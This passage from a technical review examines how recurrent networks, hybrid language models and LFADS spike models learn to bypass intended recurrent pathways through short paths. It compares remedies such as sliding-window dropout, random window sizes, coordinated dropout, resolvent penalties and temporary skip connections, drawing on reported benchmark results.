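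To see what the recurrent weights did, Hawes and Nolan split the matrix into *modes*, each a pattern of connections across many units. The two strongest modes tracked the agent's position. When the researchers removed either mode's feedback onto itself, the agent earned no reward on uncued trials. This feedback runs mostly between different units, so the network had learned to depend on distributed recurrent connections rather than simply on self-connected units, although its architecture didn't require this.

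The memory affected the agent even on trials where the cue made it unnecessary. When Hawes and Nolan fixed the position signal at a value for a place far from the zone, the agent ignored the cue and didn't stop. It responded to the cue only when its internal position was close to the zone. The cue appeared only inside the zone, so the current input would have been enough on these trials. One explanation is that a network that has to learn its position for half of the trials also uses it on the others. However, when Hawes and Nolan kept only some modes of the recurrent matrix and halved the agent's speed, the agent still earned rewards on cued trials after it had stopped earning them on uncued ones. The cued trials therefore depended less on the full matrix.

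Only about half of the networks that Hawes and Nolan trained reached the required performance. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task, the changing mix of training data, and vanishing or exploding gradients. The failures in Soo and colleagues' separated networks are weak evidence against separation, because networks without separation also fail often.

Constraints also reduce capacity. If a designer divides the hidden units into three equal populations and removes the weights between the first and the last, the network keeps seven ninths of its recurrent weights but only a third of its input weights and a third of its readout weights. A larger network can make up for this loss. Having fewer connections isn't always a handicap, since the sparse networks that Khona and colleagues trained learned faster than fully connected ones.

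The most serious drawback of the mask is that it limits how the model can be interpreted. If the mask allows memory to be stored in only one place, finding it there is not evidence about where a brain would store it. Researchers can learn only about what the mask left open, such as how the population sustains the memory or which variables pass from one area to the next.

The three-area networks show how the choice of architecture can build in a conclusion. In the 2023 paper, Kleinman and colleagues compared the networks with recordings from two areas of monkey cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex. Area 1 resembled the prefrontal cortex and Area 3 resembled the premotor cortex, which they found remarkable because they had not trained the networks to match the recordings. But they chose this architecture because earlier work had shown that its last area,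 like the premotor cortex, contained little information about colour. The match with Area 3 is therefore not independent evidence. The comparison with the prefrontal cortex was new, but Area 1 was almost certain to contain colour information because it is the only area that receives the colour input.

The drop in colour information was also much smaller in the monkeys. Decoders recovered the colour with 57% accuracy from the prefrontal cortex and 51% from the premotor cortex, compared with 93% and 51% from Areas 1 and 3 of the networks. The mask alone didn't produce the result, which supports the model. Networks with the same three areas retained colour when they lacked the other biological constraints. Training the same network with and without each constraint, as Kleinman and colleagues did, is the best available way to guard against a circular argument.

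Experiments on animals can still overturn a modular design. One proposal was that rats accumulate evidence in the anterodorsal striatum, and that the frontal orienting fields, a region of the frontal cortex, then turn the total into a choice. A modeller could build this in as two modules with a one-way connection. *A multi-region recurrent circuit for evidence accumulation in rats* (2024) reports that the two regions represent the accumulated evidence indistinguishably and pass it in both directions. Silencing the connections from the frontal region back to the striatum, which the one-way model would leave out, affected the rats' behaviour throughout the accumulation period.

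## Which training methods weaken the short path without removing it?

A mask removes a short path permanently, so it is unsuitable when the finished network should keep that path. A hybrid language model, for example, predicts better when attention gives it a precise view of recent tokens. Several training methods keep the short path but make it unreliable or penalize its use during training, so that the recurrent part has to learn as well. Another method adds temporary short paths to help the recurrent part learn.

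### Switching the path off at random

The simplest method is to switch the short path off in a random fraction $p$ of training steps. In the three-weight network, with direct weight $d$, two-hop path $ab$ and target 1, training then minimises on average

$$\frac{1-p}{2}\,(1 - d - ab)^2 + \frac{p}{2}\,(1 - ab)^2.$$

Ordinary training can stop at any solution with $d + ab = 1$. Here the second term is zero only if $ab = 1$, and the first is then zero only if $d = 0$. So whenever $p$ is above zero, the longer path carries everything in the only perfect solution.

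How long this takes depends on $p$. In a numerical solution of the equations with starting weights of 0.1 on the two-hop path, that path gets halfway to the target in a little over 3 units of training time when $p$ is 0.5, compared with 2.3 units if it were the only path. When $p$ is 0.1, it takes nearly 20 units, because the direct path fits the target first and the two-hop path then learns mainly from the few steps without the direct path.

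The calculation assumes that the longer path can produce the whole target. If it could supply at most 0.6 of the target, training would raise its contribution to 0.6 and leave the other 0.4 to the direct path. Recurrent states in language models are usually limited in this way, because a state of fixed size can't reproduce everything that attention reads from recent tokens.

### Three remedies for converted models

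After finding that converted hybrids bypass their linear attention, Benfeghoul and colleagues tried three remedies. The first is to train linear attention alone and add the window only at inference. This works only if the two parts cover different tokens. When linear attention also covered the tokens inside the window, the hybrid's score fell from 66.0% to 63.3% on Mistral-7B and from 67.9% to 51.4% on Llama3-8B. Benfeghoul and colleagues suspect that the fixed equal weighting of the two parts caused the drop.

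The second remedy, HedgeCATs, starts with the same training of linear attention but then fine-tunes the model briefly with both parts active. The third, Scheduled Sliding-window Dropout (SSD), switches the window off at random during fine-tuning. Benfeghoul and colleagues tried three schedules, which could change after each pass through the data:

- Falling dropout: the window is off 90% of the time in the first pass, 75% in the second and 50% after that. It covers 32 tokens.
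- Fixed dropout: the window is off half of the time and covers 16 tokens.
- Growing window: the window is off half of the time and covers 4 tokens in the first pass, then 8, 16, 32 and 64.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the six benchmarks, with both parts active and with the window alone.

| Method | Passes | Mistral-7B, both | Mistral-7B, window only | Llama3-8B, both | Llama3-8B, window only |
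|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeCATs | 1 | 65.85 | 65.09 | 68.99 | 66.02 |
| HedgeCATs | 5 | 65.34 | 64.90 | 68.09 | 66.37 |
| SSD, falling dropout | 1 | 66.15 | 62.39 | 68.12 | 62.65 |
| SSD, falling dropout | 5 | 66.30 | 64.04 | 68.58 | 64.65 |
| SSD, fixed dropout | 1 | 64.34 | 62.41 | 68.18 | 62.68 |
| SSD, fixed dropout | 5 | 64.97 | 63.66 | 68.45 | 64.52 |
| SSD, growing window | 1 | 64.03 | 62.27 | 67.85 | 64.03 |
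| SSD, growing window | 5 | 61.42 | 60.49 | 67.45 | 64.03 |

HedgeCATs hardly solves the problem on Mistral-7B, where linear attention contributed 0.8 points after one pass and 0.4 after five. Falling dropout did better, raising the contribution to 3.8 points after one pass and 2.3 after five. On Llama3-8B, linear attention trained with falling dropout contributed 5.5 points after one pass and 3.9 after five.

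None of these contributions exceeds linear attention's contribution before fine-tuning, which was 4.4 points on Mistral-7B and 6.1 on Llama3-8B. SSD therefore seems to slow the model's shift toward relying on the window without making linear attention more useful. With falling dropout, the window-only score kept rising even though training switched the window off at least half of the time. Fine-tuning did improve overall accuracy, by 0.3 points on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Llama3-8B.

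A large contribution from linear attention can also mean that the window has become worse on its own. Five training passes with decreasing dropout gave a hybrid that scored 0.8 points higher than the LoLCATs version of Mistral-7B, but its window-only score was 1.5 points lower. The gap between the hybrid and window-only scores therefore grew by 2.3 points, and about two thirds of that increase came from the weaker window.

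Some scores reported by Benfeghoul and colleagues contradict their claim that LoLCATs hybrids consistently do worse than all the methods they propose. The LoLCATs version of Mistral-7B scored 65.48%, higher than HedgeCATs after five passes and the growing window at any stage. On Llama3.1-8B, the public LoLCATs model scored 71.1%, while adding the window afterwards gave at most 68.8%. On the other two models, the best setting of each proposed method beats LoLCATs.

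These benchmarks also contain many short questions, so they are a poor test of a memory for long texts.

### Random window sizes

Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) tested long-range recall directly in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*. Their hybrid, SWAX, alternates layers of sliding-window attention and xLSTM, a gated recurrent network that stores information about earlier tokens in a matrix, much as linear attention does. They trained models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 150 billion tokens, in sequences of about 16,000 tokens. At the smaller size, they compared attention windows of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

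The recall tests were "needle in a haystack" tasks, in which a model has to find one or more facts hidden in a long text. Averaged over all tasks and text lengths, the 1.4-billion-parameter model with the shortest window scored about 34%, compared with about 18% for the one with the longest. In texts of 131,000 tokens, models with windows of 512 tokens or fewer found a single hidden fact about 30% of the time, while the model with a 2,048-token window almost never did.

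Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to competition during training. Most of what helps predict the next token lies within the last 2,048 tokens, where softmax attention is more precise than the recurrent state. Training a model with a long window therefore does little to improve recall in its recurrent layers.

Stacking layers probably makes the problem worse. If half of the small model's 24 blocks use attention with a 2,048-token window, together they can in principle relay information across about 24,600 tokens, which is longer than a training sequence. With a 128-token window, they can relay it across only about 1,500 tokens.

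The evidence for bypass is indirect, though. With the long window, SWAX recalled facts about as well as a model with the same window and no recurrent layers, whereas the two kinds of model differed when the window was short. Cabannes and colleagues did not silence the recurrent layers to see what else they did. Those layers may still have had other uses, since Zeng and colleagues found hybrids in which linear attention prepares the query that softmax attention uses to find the answer, rather than storing the answer itself.

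Many ordinary prompts don't fit into a short window of 128 tokens, so Cabannes and colleagues randomly chose a window of either 128 or 2,048 tokens for each training batch. They used the short window half of the time for the small model and three quarters of the time for the large one. For the last 10% of training they kept the window at 2,048 tokens, and they tested the finished models with that window.

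| Model and training window | Long-range recall | Short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, 128 tokens | about 34% | 39.8% |
| 1.4 billion, 2,048 tokens | about 18% | 40.9% |
| 1.4 billion, random | 34.6% | 40.8% |
| 7 billion, 128 tokens | 34.8% | 48.8% |
| 7 billion, 2,048 tokens | 29.5% | 49.3% |
| 7 billion, random | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| 7 billion, xLSTM with no attention | 37.2% | 48.2% |

Random windows kept the recall of the short window and nearly all the benefits of the long one. However, the 7-billion-parameter model recalled facts only slightly better than a purely recurrent model of the same size. The method seems to restore the recall that the long window had suppressed, but it adds little more.

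At the larger size, recall depended on how often training used the short window. Using it half of the time gave a recall score of 30.8%, hardly better than never using it. Using it 90% of the time gave 34.6%. Both scores were below the result for using it three quarters of the time. Cabannes and colleagues found these settings by trial, and the best proportion differed between the two sizes.

Perplexity would have been a poor criterion for choosing the window. Among the fixed-window models, the one with the longest window had the lowest perplexity but the worst recall at long distances.

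### Hiding the answer from the input

Neuroscientists also use recurrent networks to estimate firing rates from recorded spikes. One such model, LFADS (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems), is a sequential autoencoder, which means it learns to reproduce its input sequence. An encoder processes the spikes from a trial and sets the starting state of a second RNN, the decoder, whose dynamics generate each neuron's firing rate. Because brain areas also receive signals from elsewhere, a third RNN can feed a changing input into the decoder.

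The decoder's dynamics are the intended pathway, but the input channel can bypass them. Nobody knows the true firing rates in a real recording, so training compares the model's output with the recorded spikes. The model can score very well by copying each spike through the input channel to the output.

Keshtkaran and Pandarinath (2019), in *Enabling hyperparameter optimization in sequential autoencoders for spiking neural data*, trained 200 LFADS models with different settings on simulated neurons whose true firing rates they knew. Some models reproduced the spikes very well but estimated the underlying rates very badly. Testing the models on new trials did not reveal the problem, because a model also receives the new trial's spikes as input and can copy those too.

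Their remedy, *coordinated dropout*, hides a random set of entries from the input at each training step and calculates the error only on the hidden entries. An entry is one neuron's spike count in one time bin. A linear autoencoder shows why this prevents copying. Let $m_j$ be 1 if the network receives entry $y_j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the output and the slope of the squared error for each weight are

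$$\hat y_i = \sum_j U_{ij}\, m_j\, y_j, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial U_{ij}} \propto (1 - m_i)\, m_j\, (\hat y_i - y_i)\, y_j.$$

The weight $U_{ii}$ copies entry $i$ to itself, and its gradient contains the factor $(1 - m_i)\,m_i$. Each entry is either hidden or visible, so this factor is always zero and training never changes the weight. Hiding entries from the input wouldn't be enough if the error still included the visible entries, because the network could reduce the error by copying them.

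Keshtkaran and Pandarinath tested this on 40 noisy signals driven by five shared factors. Ordinary training turned $U$ into the identity matrix, which outputs its input unchanged. When 20% of entries were hidden at each step, the weights that copy each signal to itself stayed untrained, and the network estimated the noise-free signals much better.

The same argument applies to larger networks, although they have no diagonal to inspect. When a spike count is missing from the input, the network can estimate only the part of it that other neurons and other moments predict. This assumes that the noise in different entries is independent. If two channels recorded the same neuron, for instance, the network could copy spikes from one channel to the other.

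Hiding 30% of entries during training made the error of LFADS models on new trials a reliable measure of how well they estimated the true rates. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath then combined coordinated dropout with an automatic search for good settings and applied both to data from 150 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex. These models still decoded hand movements well with a tenth of the training data, whereas models with fixed settings got much worse. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of coordinated dropout from that of the search.

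*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* describes a later use of coordinated dropout to discourage LFADS from passing its input straight through. The main risk is underfitting. If a recording contains few neurons, hiding some may remove information the model needs.

Coordinated dropout prevents copying but doesn't guarantee that the model uses the decoder's dynamics. The input channel can still carry an estimate based on other neurons' activity in the same time bin. Hiding all neurons in a bin at once would force the model to rely on other time bins.

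### A penalty on whole paths

Sharma and colleagues penalise paths in proportion to their strength. They add to the training error a term $\beta \sum |R_{io}|$, where $R_{io}$ is the part of the resolvent that links inputs to outputs. For their networks, which have no direct input-to-output weights,

$$R_{io} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{8} \alpha^{\ell+2} K_\ell, \qquad \alpha = 0.8.$$

The analysis of trained networks divides by the largest eigenvalue, but the penalty does not. If it did, training could lower the penalty by increasing that eigenvalue, without weakening any path.

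The usual alternative to the resolvent penalty is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It applies to every weight, whether or not it lies on a route from input to output, and it favours short paths. If every connection has a weight of 1, a path of $k$ hops has an L1 penalty of $k$ and a resolvent penalty of $0.8^k$, which falls with each extra hop.

Despite that discount, the resolvent penalty doesn't by itself make a network use its recurrent connections when a short path is enough, because a recurrent weight strengthens paths at many lags at once and the penalty covers all of them. Suppose a cue stays on for two steps and a single linear unit with self-weight $w$ has to report it at the second. With no memory ($w = 0$), the penalty is 0.64. With perfect memory ($w = 1$), it is 1.39, because the sum includes lags longer than the trial. The penalty is lowest at a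 self-weight of about 0.125, where the previous step supplies only 11% of the output.

Sharma and colleagues compared the two penalties on the averaging task and on the version in which the signal alternates with noise. They trained ten networks at each of ten penalty strengths. The best networks with the resolvent penalty had lower test error than the best with L1 on both tasks, and strengthening the resolvent penalty did less harm than strengthening L1. However, the best L1 strength was the weakest one they tried, so a weaker L1 penalty might have reduced the difference.

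On the averaging task, the resolvent penalty made the contributions of all time steps nearly equal. Averaging requires this, and a network can't do it without recurrent connections. The result on the alternating task is harder to explain, because the penalty mainly weakened the paths of two, four and six hops, which carry the signal, and left the noise paths relatively unchanged. Sharma and colleagues consider this consistent with the task's structure, but a penalty that improved the routing would presumably weaken the noise paths first.

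Both tasks need information from earlier steps, so neither tests whether the penalty prevents a shortcut. Penalizing $K_0$ alone would be a more direct way to discourage one. In the three-weight network, adding $0.1\,|d|$ to the error eventually drives the direct weight to zero, but this takes about 23 units of training time. Without the direct path, the two-hop path would reach the same strength in about 4 units.

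### Temporary skips through time

Short paths can also help training. When Keshtkaran and Pandarinath configured an LFADS model without the input channel, its performance collapsed on small datasets. They suspect this happened because the error signal had to travel back through two RNNs over the whole trial, whereas the input channel provides a shorter route.

Soo and colleagues use short paths deliberately to train leaky networks on long tasks. During training, they add a connection from the hidden state at one step to the hidden state $\theta$ steps later:

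$$h_{t+\theta} = (1-\beta)\, h_t + \beta\, h^{base}_{t+\theta}.$$

Here $h^{base}_{t+\theta}$ is the state the network would reach without the skip. The mixing ratio $\beta$ starts at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and rises over the first 20,000 training steps to 1, which removes the skip. This gradual removal is called annealing. In a second version, the skip carries an estimate of the later state, made in one large time step, instead of the old state.

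The skips help because they keep the error signal from vanishing. In a leaky unit without recurrent support, about one part in a billion of the error signal survives a two-second delay of 400 steps. With a skip every 40 steps and $\beta$ at one half, about 0.3% survives. The recurrent weights can then start to learn from the cue.

The table shows how many training steps networks took to reach the required performance. The last column gives the best result across both kinds of skip and both reported skip lengths (10 and 40 steps).

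| Task | Ordinary training | With temporary skips |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed match to category | 1,960 | 2,440 |
| Delayed non-match to category | 2,030 | 2,520 |
| Delayed non-match to sample | 11,670 | 9,930 |
| Delayed match to sample | 13,240 | 10,410 |
| Delayed decision with distractors | 19,000 | 10,180 |
| Delayed decision | 24,130 | 10,550 |
| Delayed decision from two senses | 34,340 | 10,710 |
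| Delayed response in the opposite direction | failed | 10,050 |
| Delayed response in the same direction | failed | 10,030 |

Skips reduced the number of training steps on seven of the nine tasks and slowed training slightly on the two easiest. Soo and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for each kind of skip and report the best, which favours the skips somewhat. But choosing the best settings can't easily explain success on two tasks that networks never learned with ordinary training. On those two tasks, the second version succeeded with 40-step skips and failed with 10-step ones.

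Skips can also be placed where the task needs them. On the task with an unannounced rule that lasts for several trials, 71 of 100 networks succeeded with regular 40-step skips of the first kind, compared with 67 without any. When Soo and colleagues added connections between the starts of consecutive trials, 81 succeeded.

These skips connect one hidden state to another, so the cue still has to enter the hidden units, persist there and reach the output through the readout. Learning through the skips therefore trains the input and readout weights that the recurrent solution will need, whereas learning through a direct input-to-output weight does not.

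A skip can also leave the best recurrent solution unchanged. In a linear unit with self-weight $w$, the fraction of a value that remains after one skip interval is $(1-\beta) + \beta w^\theta$. If the task requires the unit to hold the value perfectly, this fraction must be 1, and the positive solution is $w = 1$ whatever $\beta$ is. Removing the skip then has no effect on the trained unit. By contrast, a direct weight $d$ in the three-weight network changes the solution, because the longer path only has to supply $1 - d$.

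A permanent skip could still become a shortcut because it copies old activity forward. A network could use it as memory and offset any fading with a large readout. Once the skip weakens, the error returns and the recurrent weights have to store the memory instead. Most of the best runs reached the required performance after 10,000 to 13,000 steps, before annealing ended. If training stops at that point, removing any remaining skips and retesting the network would show whether it still depends on them.

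### What each method requires

Most of these methods require the designer to identify the short path before training. The resolvent penalty is the exception, but it is also the only one not designed to treat short and long paths differently.

| Method | What the designer must know | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Window added after training | which part is the short path, and an original model to imitate | 3 to 6% of the original model's accuracy |
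| HedgeCATs | the same, and when to stop fine-tuning | 3 to 5% |
| SSD with falling dropout | the same, and a dropout schedule | 3 to 4% |
| Random window sizes | the distances that should need recurrence, and how often to use the short window | almost none on short tasks |
| Coordinated dropout | which input each output could copy | possible underfitting with few neurons |
| Resolvent penalty | only the strength of the penalty | lower error than L1 on two small tasks |
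| Temporary skips | the skip length, mixing ratio and schedule | slower training on two easy tasks |

The percentages for converted models include the drop from replacing full attention, so they overstate the drop from weakening the window. LoLCATs, which doesn't weaken the window, still lost 3 to 5%.

Random suppression is easiest when the short path is a separate part of the model, such as an attention window. In an ordinary RNN, the two-hop path shares its weights with the recurrent routes, but a designer could adapt the test that computes the output from a copy of the hidden activity that leaves out the current input. Using that copy in a random half of training steps would suppress the two-hop path and leave the recurrent routes intact. This wouldn't suit a task whose output depends on the latest input, because the output couldn't be correct in those steps.
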